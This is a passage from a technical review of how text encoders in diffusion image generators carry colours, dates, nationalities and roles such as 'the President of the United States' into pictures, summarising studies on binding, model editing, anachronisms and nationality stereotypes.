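*Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) tested which vectors carry a colour in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by encoding pairs of prompts, such as "blue apple" and "apple", and swapping vectors between the two encodings. All four conditions kept the colour word's vector in place.

| Vectors taken from the prompt without the colour | Resulting pictures |
|---|---|
| None | The colour appears, but unusual combinations look like paintings |
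| Object word | The colour appears, with the same loss of realism |
| End-of-text and padding | Realistic, but unusual colours such as the apple's blue tend to vanish |
| Object word, end-of-text and padding | Realistic, but the colour can vanish even from a green car |

In the last condition, the U-Net could still read the vector for "green", but the car did not turn green. The colour affected the image mainly through the end-of-text and padding vectors, and to a lesser extent through the vector for "car", which carried information from the preceding word "green". A cue's own token vector may therefore have little effect on the image in such a system, even though the image model can read it directly through cross-attention. The evidence is a handful of example pictures rather than counts, and it concerns colours, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to dates or nationalities.

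Zhuang and colleagues also divided the end-of-text and padding vectors into three blocks and let only one block at a time carry the colour. The earliest block was enough to colour the object, while the later blocks gave a faint colour or none. In prompts with two objects, such as a bird and a car, the attention maps for the two nouns covered separate areas, but those for the padding vectors covered both objects. Zhuang and colleagues attribute fused objects and colours leaking between objects to this overlap.

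*Padding Tone* seems to contradict them. When it replaced the padding vectors in Stable Diffusion 2 with ones computed without the prompt, the pictures hardly changed. A likely reason is that version 1.4 pads the sequence with copies of its most informative token and version 2.1 does not. The exchange experiment also replaced the end-of-text vector, so some of the apparent effect of padding may come from that vector. Leakage through padding is therefore probably limited to the oldest systems, though leakage through the end-of-text vector may occur in newer ones too.

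The remedy proposed in *Magnet* changes only the vector of each object word:

ĉ = c + α v_pos − β v_neg

Here c is the original vector for a word such as "ball". v_pos is the average change in the word vectors of five similar objects when "blue" comes before them, and v_neg is the same average for "red". The factors α and β set the strength of the correction. On 240 prompts with two coloured objects each, the correction raised the share of objects that annotators judged to have the right colour from 59.1 to 74.0 per cent. The image model's weights stayed the same, so it could already use a clear link between colour and object when the word vector supplied one. This supports the claim that binding errors come from CLIP, at least in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

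### Pictures from unfinished encodings

A text encoder builds its vectors over many layers. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) visualised the intermediate stages by stopping the encoder early, applying its final normalisation step and passing the result to the image model. They did this with two U-Net models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (which uses a version of CLIP) and DeepFloyd IF (which uses T5).

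In DeepFloyd, prompts for a single object began to work between layers 4 and 16, those for an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and those for two coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Earlier layers behaved like a "bag of concepts", producing pictures that contained the right things but related them incorrectly. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake with a cloud as decoration, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. Stable Diffusion showed a similar progression.

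With CLIP, the first noun to appear was usually the first one in the sentence, while with T5 it was more often the noun that the other depended on grammatically, wherever it was in the sentence. This fits T5's training on text alone.

Pictures of 30 celebrities also took shape gradually. A human figure appeared first, and a recognisable face appeared only in the final layers. So when a prompt names a person, the encoder seems to establish much of what that person looks like.

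Some of the failures originated in the encoder. For the prompt "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced each object in the right colour, but the last layer did not combine them. Of the prompts with two coloured objects that failed persistently, 70 per cent for Stable Diffusion and 40 per cent for DeepFloyd had at least one object that never appeared correctly at any earlier layer.

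The method might miss a relation that an intermediate layer already contains, because the image model learned to read finished vectors and might not be able to use the relation in its earlier form. Toker and colleagues also based their main findings on prompts that succeeded at the last layer, which guarantees that the relation appears by the end. Still, the order in which objects, colours and relations emerged is hard to explain unless the encoder's later layers help to connect the words.

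### Taking the context out of every word

Both of those studies examined U-Nets. Spingarn and colleagues asked in June 2026 whether diffusion transformers also need an encoder that connects the words. They replaced each token vector with an average that did not depend on the rest of the prompt. For a word w at position p, the average is

ē(w, p) = (1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} E_p(s)

where S is a set of unrelated sentences with w at position p, and E_p(s) is the encoder's vector at that position in sentence s. For the final word of "a red cube and a blue ball", S contains sentences on all sorts of subjects whose seventh word is "ball". The influence of "red", "cube" and "blue" averages out, while the meaning and position of "ball" remain. Most of the sentences came from two large caption collections, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more where a token was rare or a word had several pieces.

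They compared this position-tagged bag of words with two versions that keep less information. A bag of words averages each word over sentences that contain it in any position, so it discards word order. A bag of tokens does the same for each token separately, so it also discards how tokens combine into words. For example, "housework" and "workhouse" both consist of "house" and "work", so a bag of tokens represents them identically.

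The image models received no new training. A vision-language model, Gemma-3, compared each resulting picture with one made from the full vectors and judged which followed the prompt better, or that neither clearly did. The non-inferiority rate is the percentage of comparisons that a version won or tied. In the table, these rates are averages over three sets of prompts, and the binding scores come from GenEval, a standard test that checks whether each object has the right colour.

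| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority of bag of tokens | 44 | 49 | 36 |
| Non-inferiority of bag of words | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| Non-inferiority of position-tagged words | 67 | 65 | 62 |
| Non-inferiority of full vectors to position-tagged words | 75 | 81 | 91 |
| Binding score with full vectors | 52.0 | 54.8 | 66.8 |
| Binding score with position-tagged words | 49.8 | 55.1 | 49.5 |

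Position-tagged words did at least as well as the alternative in about 65 per cent of comparisons, while the full vectors did so in 70 to 90 per cent for most models and prompt sets. The full vectors are therefore better, but by less than one would expect if the image model relied on the encoder to work out every connection. In a small study, 25 human judges saw no significant difference for about 60 per cent of the prompts.

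The non-inferiority rate can be high even when the pictures are wrong, because Gemma-3 was instructed to count two poor pictures as a draw. Even with full vectors, Stable Diffusion 3 put the colours on the right objects only about half the time. The binding scores are therefore the more direct evidence. They support Spingarn and colleagues for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, whose scores barely changed when the context was removed.

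The position-tagged results do not support the same conclusion for FLUX.2, which the study tested in its small Klein version. Without context, its binding score fell by 17 points, its score for showing two objects at all fell from 92.7 to 58.9, and it lost its advantage in binding over the two older systems. Describing the position-tagged results as on par with the full vectors is too generous here. The image model in FLUX.2 evidently uses the connections that its language-model encoder supplies.

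Position-tagged words also did worse on long, detailed prompts, where their non-inferiority rate was 47.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3, 57.0 for FLUX.1 and 41.5 for FLUX.2. Without the position tags it was below 20 per cent for all three, so word order matters more as prompts grow. The weakest results were on prompts for written text in the picture, at 27, 37 and 24 per cent. An encoder gives a word in quotation marks a different vector from the same word without them, which helps the image model write the word "cat" rather than draw a cat, but averaging over unrelated sentences removes that difference.

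### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The same substitution made the older systems' images much worse. On DrawBench, a set of demanding prompts, the position-tagged vectors won or tied in only 0.2 per cent of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4 per cent with SDXL. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that a U-Net depends on its encoder for linguistic structure, whereas a diffusion transformer can derive that structure itself.

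That may not be the whole explanation. An image model that had lost only the connections would still draw a cube and a ball, perhaps in each other's colours, but the U-Nets' pictures bore no relation to the prompt. Averaging over unrelated sentences also removes the prompt's content from the end-of-text vector, which these two systems rely on heavily. Some of the collapse may therefore come from how CLIP concentrates information in that vector, rather than from the U-Net's design.

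In a further experiment, Spingarn and colleagues separated the two possibilities by giving a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer token vectors from the same frozen T5. Each model had 30 million parameters and was trained on 10,000 simple pictures of coloured shapes. With position-tagged words in place of the full vectors, the diffusion transformer reached a non-inferiority rate of 67.56 per cent and the U-Net reached 26.27 per cent. The design of the image model therefore matters even when the encoder is the same. The U-Net's rate was far above SDXL's 4 per cent, which would fit the idea that CLIP contributes to SDXL's collapse, though the prompts were much easier. The experiment used only 288 different prompts and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a narrow basis for a general rule about the two designs.

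One reason for the difference may lie in the joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which *Padding Tone* writes as

A = softmax([Q_txt, Q_img] [K_txt, K_img]ᵀ / √d)

The text tokens have their own queries, so inside the image model "ball" in seventh place can take in information from "blue" in sixth place. This second round of language processing can make up for what the encoder left out. A U-Net's cross-attention doesn't provide one, because only the image positions have queries.

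However, a diffusion transformer does not need joint attention to bind attributes. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained image models with ordinary cross-attention on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Instead of using a text encoder, they assigned each token a fixed random vector and added a code for its position. The model gave both shapes the right colours in 85.5 per cent of pictures. Without the position code, this fell to 41.5 per cent, although 86 per cent of pictures still had the right shapes. The lower figure is close to what the model would achieve by assigning the two colours at random, as expected when it has no information about word order.

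They then traced how the model placed the objects. One attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) responded to words such as "above" and marked the region of the picture where the first object belonged. A head in a later layer used that mark to draw the right shape there. Switching off the first head cut the accuracy of spatial relations from 67 to 33 per cent. The image tokens were thus where the model combined information from separate words. Model size also mattered, as the smallest of the four image models matched colours to the right objects in only about 20 per cent of pictures.

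When Wang and colleagues trained the same design with T5, it reached similar accuracy in a different way. T5 had already mixed the spatial relation into the vector for the second shape, and the image model learned to read it from there. Hiding the word "above" made little difference, while hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy by 50 per cent. This shortcut was fragile, as adding "the" before the second object reduced accuracy on spatial relations from 0.81 to 0.50 with T5 but barely changed it with random vectors. A version with CLIP also read the relation from the second shape word, though it tolerated the extra "the".

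So a diffusion transformer can work out who has which attribute from the words and their order, but does not always do so. If the encoder already links each attribute to the right person, the image model may learn during training to depend on that link, which would also explain FLUX.2's losses.

An image model may read the prompt only briefly. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-Image, whose encoder is a language model that wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template. The prompt's content entered the image tokens in the first of the image model's 60 blocks. In the second block, the template tokens, which until then had carried almost no information about the prompt, picked up the object's identity from the image tokens. Later blocks drew on these template tokens. For the prompt "an apple", image tokens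 attended about eleven times as much to the five template tokens as to the two words of the prompt.

To test what this attention did, Li and colleagues copied the computations of individual attention heads from a run for "a banana" into a run for "an apple". This produced a banana when they copied about 18 per cent of the heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt, but not when they copied the heads that attended most to it. Low attention to "1943" would therefore be weak evidence that the date has no effect on the picture. The experiments covered the identity of simple objects, not the appearance of people. But when the information about the object was too weak, the model often produced a generic human portrait, which it also produced from an empty prompt.

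The design of the image model strongly affects whether diversity can depend on context. With Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1, the picture can still depend on "German", "1943" and "soldier" together when the encoder fails to connect them, because the image model can make the connection. With SDXL or Stable Diffusion 2.1, the connection has to come largely from CLIP, so its weakness in binding is a more serious limit, especially when the prompt describes two people with different attributes.

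### Names of more than one word

The position-tagged bag of words keeps the pieces of a single word together but represents each word of a name separately. In "Martin Luther King", the vector for "King" would be an average over unrelated sentences, many of them about monarchs. "Founding Fathers" would likewise become one vector for "Founding" and another for "Fathers". The image model itself would have to recognise the combination from words that mean something else on their own. Spingarn and colleagues did not test multi-word names separately, but they suggest that extending their representation from words to multi-word idioms might improve the results.

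When the image model reads the full vectors, the encoder can take context into account, because CLIP's causal mask allows "King" to draw on "Martin Luther". When *Follow the Flow* generated pictures from single token vectors in SDXL-Turbo, most were abstract or unrelated to the item that the tokens described. When one vector represented an item of several tokens, it was usually the last token's.

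Gemma-3's comparisons also would not have detected a change in diversity. Gemma-3 compared one pair of pictures at a time on whether each followed the prompt, so position-tagged vectors could have changed the range of people across a hundred pictures of a doctor or a soldier without lowering the score.

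## Era, nationality and names in the encoder

Coloured cubes and spheres are convenient for testing a text encoder, but the claim about diversity concerns dates, nationalities and names. "Red" describes something visible, and the difficulty is attaching it to the right object. "1943" and "the President of the United States" don't describe anyone's appearance, so the difficulty is more in retrieving the right facts.

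The proof about identical encodings can be used to test for such cues, even when outsiders cannot inspect the encoder. If two prompts differ only in the century and their pictures differ consistently, the encodings must differ, and the image model must be using the difference. The test is inconclusive when the pictures stay the same, because the cue or the fact may be missing, or the image model may use neither.

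### Dates in CLIP's vectors

Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, tested how well CLIP and similar models can date objects. They collected 10,091 pictures of cars, mobile phones, ships, musical instruments, aircraft and weapons from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, each with the year in which the object first appeared. They then encoded 325 prompts of the form "Was built in the year 1943", one for every year from 1700 to 2024, and dated each picture by choosing

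ŷ = the year y with the largest value of u · w_y

where u is the vector for the picture and w_y is the pooled vector for the prompt with year y.

CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder is one of the two in SDXL, missed the true year by 7.0 years on average. A version of OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG, the other type of encoder in SDXL, missed it by 8.2 years. Average errors across all 37 models ranged from 6.2 to 145 years, and the weakest models had small networks or less suitable training data.

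Cars and phones make up 87 per cent of the pictures and are the easy cases. One of the best models had an average error of 2.6 years on cars and 2.7 on phones, but 18 years on ships and 33 on musical instruments. The phones all date from 1984 or later, so a model that recognised phones and dated every one to 2004 would never be more than 20 years out. An error of 2.7 years is much better than that, but the overall average mostly reflects consumer products of recent decades.

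CLIP's average error depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 48 years when the prompt was just the number, 20 with "Year 1943" and 9 with "Was built in the year 1943". On a second measure, which gives full marks to any answer within a tolerance of 5 to 20 years, CLIP still scored 0.70 out of 1 with the bare number, so most of its answers were probably close, while a minority were wrong by a century or more. The extra words presumably make it clear that the number is a date and not a price or a house number. The "in" of "a German soldier in 1943" may help in the same way, although Tekaya and colleagues did not test prompts of that kind.

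The test compares a text vector with an image vector, so these errors include losses from both encoders. CLIP's cosine similarity also failed to reveal most of the colour information in its text vectors. The text vectors may therefore separate the years better than the dating errors suggest.

Tekaya and colleagues also looked at the text vectors alone, using a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. They reduced each of the 325 year vectors to a single number with kernel PCA, a method that finds the main ways a set of vectors varies. Sorting the years by that number put them almost in chronological order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. In three dimensions, the years formed a curve running from 1700 to 2024, and pictures of dated objects fell near the matching part of the curve.

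They then fitted a smooth curve through the text vectors for the years and dated each picture by the nearest point on the curve. With 13 dimensions instead of the original 512, the average error was about 9 years, slightly better than the 9.5 years from comparing the picture with every prompt. Adding more dimensions hardly helped. Neighbouring years share most of their digits, so spelling may explain part of the order among the text vectors, but it can't explain why a photograph of an old car is placed near the right decade.

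A compact and orderly representation helps an image model, because its learned linear maps can pick out a few directions from a text vector. But the 325 prompts differed only in the year, so the year was bound to account for most of the variation between them. In a prompt that also describes a soldier, a street and a camera angle, the year makes up a smaller share of the representation.

The pictures also show objects rather than people. CLIP evidently links "1965" with the shape of a 1965 car, but this doesn't show whether it links "1943" with the people who served in a particular army. The best evidence on that comes from generated images.

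### What a date changes in the picture

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, in prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". The periods were the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st and five decades of the 20th. They generated ten pictures per prompt with each of three models, 30,000 in total. The models were SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1. Each model produced 1,000 pictures per period, from prompts that differed between periods only in the date.

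A classifier sorted the pictures by style. To find anachronisms, GPT-4o listed modern objects that might wrongly appear for each prompt, and three vision-language models then voted on whether each object was in the picture. The votes matched human judgments 75 per cent of the time, so the rates in the table are approximate.

| | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | two versions of CLIP | the same two, with T5 | CLIP and T5 |
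| Main style, 17th century | engraving, 93% | painting, 86% | painting, 88% |
| Main style, 1930s | monochrome photograph, 73% | monochrome photograph, 79% | monochrome photograph, 77% |
| Main style, 21st century | illustration, 83% | colour photograph, 94% | colour photograph, 84% |
| Pictures with an anachronism, by century | below 5% | 15 to about 20% | 12 to 13% |

The date in a prompt reaches the image model and changes what it draws, even in SDXL, which uses only CLIP to encode text. The effect is hard to override. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and added a negative prompt to discourage black and white, 83 per cent of its 17th-century pictures still looked like engravings.

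But the same systems also put modern objects in historical scenes. Stable Diffusion 3 did so most often, in about 20 per cent of its 19th-century pictures and 25 per cent of those set in the 1930s. Examples include headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić conclude that the models do not cleanly separate historical periods in their internal representations. If so, that would give some support to the premise that encoders represent cues badly.

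But they examined only pictures, and the differences between the three systems are evidence against the idea that CLIP loses information about the period. Stable Diffusion 3 uses the same two CLIP encoders as SDXL and adds a third encoder, so it receives at least as much information about the period, yet it produced anachronisms at least three times as often. It is therefore very unlikely that Stable Diffusion 3 puts a modern iron into 17th-century pictures because CLIP's vectors lack the date. Part of SDXL's advantage may come from its engraving style, since engravings show less detail and few of those in its training data would include headphones.

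The kinds of anachronism suggest another cause. Modern clothing was the most common, but it appeared in only a small share of the pictures where it could have. Modern ironing equipment was rarer overall because few prompts involve ironing, yet Stable Diffusion 3 included it every time GPT-4o had predicted it for the 17th century. Some prompts also nearly specify a modern object, such as "a person communicating using a device". It looks as if the date and the activity both influence the picture, but the activity has more influence on objects closely tied to it. Something similar may have happened when DALL·E drew an able-bodied woman leading a meeting. If the encoder had simply blurred the periods together, the styles should have blurred too.

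### People from other centuries

The people in the pictures also changed with the date. According to a face classifier, SDXL's 1,000 pictures for the 17th century showed about 930 men and 70 women, while Stable Diffusion 3's pictures for the 1950s showed 700 women and 300 men. All three systems depicted overwhelmingly white people for the earlier periods and a wider range of people only for the most recent ones. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić added no diversity instruction to the prompts, so these differences came from the systems' ordinary training.

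This result is hard to reconcile with the overall claim that a CLIP encoder prevents diversity that depends on context. SDXL uses CLIP encoders, and the mix of people it generates still varies with the century in the prompt.

There are two reasons for caution. Face classifiers learn mainly from photographs, so they may label an engraved face on pale paper as white whatever the artist intended. The date may also affect the people indirectly, through the style, if SDXL draws engravings for the 17th century and then shows the people whom old engravings usually depict. The date would then still determine the people, but its effect might weaken if the user got SDXL to produce a photograph.

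Pictures can also vary with the date and still be inaccurate. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the pictures with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity worldwide in each period. FLUX.1 showed mostly men cooking in centuries for which the estimates were mostly women. It also showed more women studying and teaching in the 17th and 18th centuries than estimated. Here too, the usual look of the activity seems to have influenced the pictures more than the period did.

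GPT-4o's estimates are a rough guide at best. They could be checked against historical statistics for only three of the 20 activity categories, from the 19th century onwards, and by continent rather than race. They differed from those statistics by 4.6 percentage points on average. A bigger problem is that the prompts don't mention a place. "A person cooking dinner in the 18th century" could reasonably call for a worldwide mix, but a user might equally have a European kitchen in mind. It is much clearer who should appear in an image of "a German soldier in 1943", because that prompt gives a nationality as well as a date.

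### Country names and nationality words

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, measured how much a country name changes a picture. They asked 540 people in 27 countries to score pictures from 1 to 5 by how well each reflected their own surroundings. The pictures showed ten common things, including a house, a kitchen, a dress and a wedding. Half of the prompts named the participant's country, as in "a typical house in Japan".

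| Average score out of 5 | Without the country | With the country |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 2.44 | 3.19 |
| DALL·E 2 | 2.34 | 3.78 |
| Both systems | 2.39 | 3.49 |
| Stable Diffusion, United States | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| Stable Diffusion, Japan | 1.94 | 3.13 |

For both systems combined, adding the country name raised the score in all 27 countries. The gain was large for Japan but small for the United States, because Stable Diffusion's default pictures already resembled American surroundings. The name therefore reached the image model and moved its output in the right direction. However, about half of the countries still scored between 3 and 3.5 with the name included. The training data may contain too few pictures of, for example, kitchens in Chile or Slovenia, and the text encoder cannot make up for that even if it preserves the country name perfectly.

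The ratings concern places and things rather than people. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023) covered a broader set of 200 concepts, including "teacher", "king" and "wedding". They gave six image generators prompts such as "a photo of Russian food", as well as prompts partly or wholly in other languages. They used OpenCLIP to find which of ten nationalities best matched the pictures.

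When an English prompt included a nationality word, Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures matched the intended nationality best in all ten cases. This result averages over many pictures, so individual ones might not match. The test is also somewhat circular, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses an OpenCLIP text encoder, which may share associations with the model that scored the pictures. But human judges, given five options for each picture in a sample from three of the generators, chose the intended culture 74 per cent of the time.

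Ventura and colleagues report that AltDiffusion, a generator with a multilingual encoder, had an accuracy of 0.8 for prompts with a translated concept and 0.5 for prompts with a nationality word, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 1.0 on both. They suggest that AltDiffusion's encoder brings the languages closer together because its training rewarded similar vectors for translations of the same word. If the Russian word for "food" gets nearly the same vector as the English one, the generator has little to indicate that the meal should be Russian. Training an encoder can therefore weaken a cue, though the cause here is the deliberate matching of languages rather than a failure to connect words.

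They also found that adding a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to "a photo of a king", without any nationality word, made Stable Diffusion draw a king with features of the corresponding culture. They then used an optimisation method to search for short strings of meaningless letters with the same effect. In a small test with six concepts per language, the best strings made the pictures match the intended nationality every time for Chinese and Hindi, 83 per cent of the time for Arabic and half of the time for Russian.

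A stray letter is enough to change who appears as the king, even though it has no grammatical connection to the king for the encoder to preserve. This contradicts the claim's second premise, that a cue can narrow the range of people only through its connection to the person. When the prompt contains only one person, the cue's presence can be enough. However, it shifts everything in the picture towards a culture, which is a problem when only one person or one feature should change.

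### When the nationality cue is too strong

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, found a more common version of the same problem. He used DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate 2,060 pictures of people from 206 countries cooking at home, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. He then labelled each picture by whether anyone in it wore traditional dress.

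They did so in 28.4 per cent of the pictures overall, and in 70.4 per cent of those for the Middle East and North Africa. The proportion was 45 per cent for cooking, and even for jogging it was 19 per cent. In 15.9 per cent of the jogging and soccer pictures, people wore clothes that were impractical for the sport. The share was 18.2 per cent for Gemini 3 and 13.6 per cent for the older DALL·E 3.

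These pictures depend too heavily on nationality. The systems associate some countries with formal or ceremonial photographs and apply that look where it makes no sense. If they had lost the nationality cue, they would dress joggers from every country alike. This is a problem for diversity interventions, because a system can respond strongly to context and still depict people wrongly.

The text encoder is only one possible source of the stereotype. A language model rewrites the prompt before DALL·E 3 generates a picture, and it often adds the word "traditional". The word appeared in 50.3 per cent of the rewritten prompts behind pictures with traditional dress and in 16.6 per cent of the others, so it accounts for some of the effect but not all.

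CLIP may also associate country names with traditional dress. Alsudais used a version of CLIP to score how well each picture matched several captions. When the captions named the country, pictures with traditional dress scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than the rest. Without the country, the gap for the same captions shrank to 0.22. So the country name explains some, but not all, of the higher scores for traditional dress. Two other models, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, favored pictures with traditional dress when the captions named the country and the other pictures when they didn't.

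His study includes only one picture per country, activity and system, so it can show patterns across a region but not how much a hundred pictures of joggers from one country would vary.

### Changing who the president is

Names and titles require the most factual knowledge. A system can draw "The President of the United States" correctly only if it has stored a connection between the office and a person.

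Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, changed that connection inside the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the image model untouched. Their method modifies a single weight matrix in one layer of CLIP, 0.24 per cent of the model's parameters. Within each layer of a transformer, a small network processes every token's vector separately. The method treats the second matrix W of that network as a memory, in which a key vector k retrieves a value vector v:

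W k ≈ v

The key k\* for the president is the average, over several prompts that contain the whole title, of the vector that reaches this matrix at the title's last word, "States". This vector can contain information from the earlier words, as the vector at "King" can after "Martin Luther", so it can represent the office rather than just the word "States".

The researchers then look for a new value v\*. They adjust the layer's output at "States" until the end-of-text vector for "The President of the United States" is close to the one for "Joe Biden", and far from those for "Donald Trump" and for unrelated captions such as "A cat". Finally, they write the new pair into the matrix:

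Ŵ = W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the title now retrieves the new value. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k. If C were the identity matrix and the key for "cat" were at right angles to k\*, the output for "cat" would not change.

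Arad and colleagues tested 100 such edits, which changed who held various roles or how some objects looked. For each edit they used five related prompts, such as "The Prince of Wales in the park", and five about neighbouring subjects that should stay the same, such as "Prince Harry". They used CLIP to classify each picture as closer to the old or the new person or object.

| | Edited prompt shows the new subject | Related prompts show the new subject | Neighbouring subjects stay the same |
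|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| No edit, new name typed into the prompt | 98.1% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| TIME, an edit to the image model's cross-attention | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| ReFACT, an edit to the text encoder | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

One small change to CLIP thus worked almost as well as typing the new name. In one case the researchers made the Prime Minister of Canada appear as the singer Beyoncé, and she also appeared when the prompt used the abbreviation "PM". The encoder's output therefore determined the gender and ethnicity of the person in the picture, although the prompt mentioned neither. Ninety edits made one after another worked nearly as well as single ones. The comparison with TIME is less informative, because TIME was designed for edits in which the old and new prompts share words, and Arad and colleagues had to adapt it.

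So CLIP can hold a fact that links a role to a person, and the image model will use it. It is harder to say whether the original fact was also in CLIP. Before the edit, the encoder may have turned the title into a vector close to the one for "Donald Trump". Or it may have passed on a vector that meant only the American president, and the image model may have supplied the face because so many captions for images of Trump included his title. In either case, a new vector close to the one for "Joe Biden" would produce Biden.

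Biden's face, however, has to come from the image model. The edit only redirects the title towards a vector that the image model could already turn into a picture of him. A correct portrait needs a link from the role to the person, which the encoder can supply, and a link from the person to a face, which the image model must have learned from pictures.

### Where the facts lie

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to find where such knowledge is stored. The researchers first added random noise to the key term in a prompt, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer followed it. They then restored the original activity of one layer at a time and checked whether the picture recovered. If restoring a layer brings back the right picture, that layer must carry the information in a usable form.

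In CLIP's text encoder, only the first self-attention layer had this effect, and only at the last word of the subject. In the U-Net, many layers contributed, and which ones mattered depended on the type of content. Its first self-attention layer mattered for artistic style but not for objects, and a cross-attention layer in the middle mattered for actions. This suggests that the U-Net holds a good deal of visual knowledge, spread over many of its layers.

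The result for CLIP seems to conflict with ReFACT, which worked best on roles at a later layer and in a different type of component. It also differs from earlier tracing studies of language models, which found factual knowledge in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that tracing reveals where information passes through as well as where it is stored. The first self-attention layer is the first place where information from "Van" can reach "Gogh". Restoring that layer gives all the later layers a nearly clean version of the name, so any knowledge stored in them can then affect the output. The experiments also dealt with objects, styles, colours and actions, so the results may not apply to people who hold an office.

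Basu, Zhao and colleagues used their result to build another editing method, which changes the first self-attention layer in under a second and can remove a style or update an outdated fact. Two methods can therefore alter the encoder's output by intervening at different depths, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the original fact was stored where the edit was made.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, found that edits of this kind are also shallower than the scores suggest. After an edit to "the President of the United States", a prompt for "the American president" could produce a distorted face that resembled neither the new person nor the picture that the original wording produced. They also criticised the scoring method, which counts a picture as a success if it is closer to Biden than to Trump, even if nobody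 would recognise Biden in it.

Their stricter test first generates pictures from the new person's name with the unedited system. An edit passes only if the edited system's pictures match the name nearly as well, within two standard deviations of the average. On ReFACT's pictures, the stricter scoring method agreed better than the other with a separate vision-language model's judgements.

Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to an edit that changes a piece of text rather than a piece of knowledge. That is a reasonable description of ReFACT, whose key comes from a single phrasing. An unedited encoder, however, may have learned from millions of captions to give the two titles similar vectors, whereas the edit had only a handful of prompts to learn from.

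### Rare names and changing offices

CLIP's image encoder also offers indirect evidence about people and places. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes individual neurons in that encoder that respond to particular people, and others that respond to regions of the world. Image generators leave out the image encoder, but CLIP's training matches text vectors to image vectors. If the image encoder distinguishes two famous people, training would therefore favor a text encoder that distinguishes them too.

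All of this concerns people who appear in a great many captioned pictures, including the 30 celebrities in Toker and colleagues' experiments, whose faces emerged only in the encoder's final layers. The pieces of a rare name may seldom have appeared together in the encoder's training data, and the image model's training data may have included no photographs of the person.

The comparison in the ReFACT experiments suggests a way to distinguish some of these failures. If a system draws the right person from the name but not from the role, it lacks the link between the two, which an edit to the encoder or a more explicit prompt can provide. If it also fails with the name, the problem is in how it represents the name or draws the face, and adding the link would not help. The same check would help diagnose the errors Wan and colleagues found in pictures of historical events, where the prompt identifies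 participants only by their role.

Titles are also difficult when their holder depends on the date. In "the President of the United States in 1863", the year comes after "States", so the causal mask keeps it out of that word's vector, which is where ReFACT writes the president's identity. The encoder must therefore retrieve the same person at "States" for 1863 as for 2023, though the end-of-text vector or a diffusion transformer could still combine the title with the year. Putting the year first, as in "In 1863, the President of the United States", would make it available when the encoder retrieves the person. A developer could compare the two versions with a few hundred pictures. If Lincoln appeared more often with the second, the first would have failed because of the order in which CLIP processes the words, even though its vectors contained both the office and the date.

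## Prompts that describe two people

In a prompt about one person, a date can narrow the range of people depicted even if the encoder records only that the date appears in the prompt. If the prompt describes two people, the system may also have to work out which of them the date applies to. In that case, weak binding between the date and the person can limit diversity in the way the original claim describes.

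Compare "a senator from 1790 beside a nurse from 2020" with "a senator from 2020 beside a nurse from 1790". The prompts contain the same words, so a pure bag of words gives them the same encoding, and the image model produces the same distribution of pictures for both. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the right share of non-white senators is 0 for 1790 and 0.4 for 2020, and that the two prompts are equally common in training. The model shows a non-white senator with probability q, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the training picture showed. On average that is

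−½ log(1 − q) − ½ [0.4 log q + 0.6 log(1 − q)]

which is lowest at q = 0.2. Training to predict noise ends at the same blend, as with the German soldiers of 1943 and 2023.

With this failure, half of the pictures for each prompt would show the senator in modern dress and the nurse in eighteenth-century dress, and every non-white senator would be in modern dress. A non-white senator in a powdered wig would point to some other fault, because an ideally trained model that only mixed up the dates would swap everything that depends on them.

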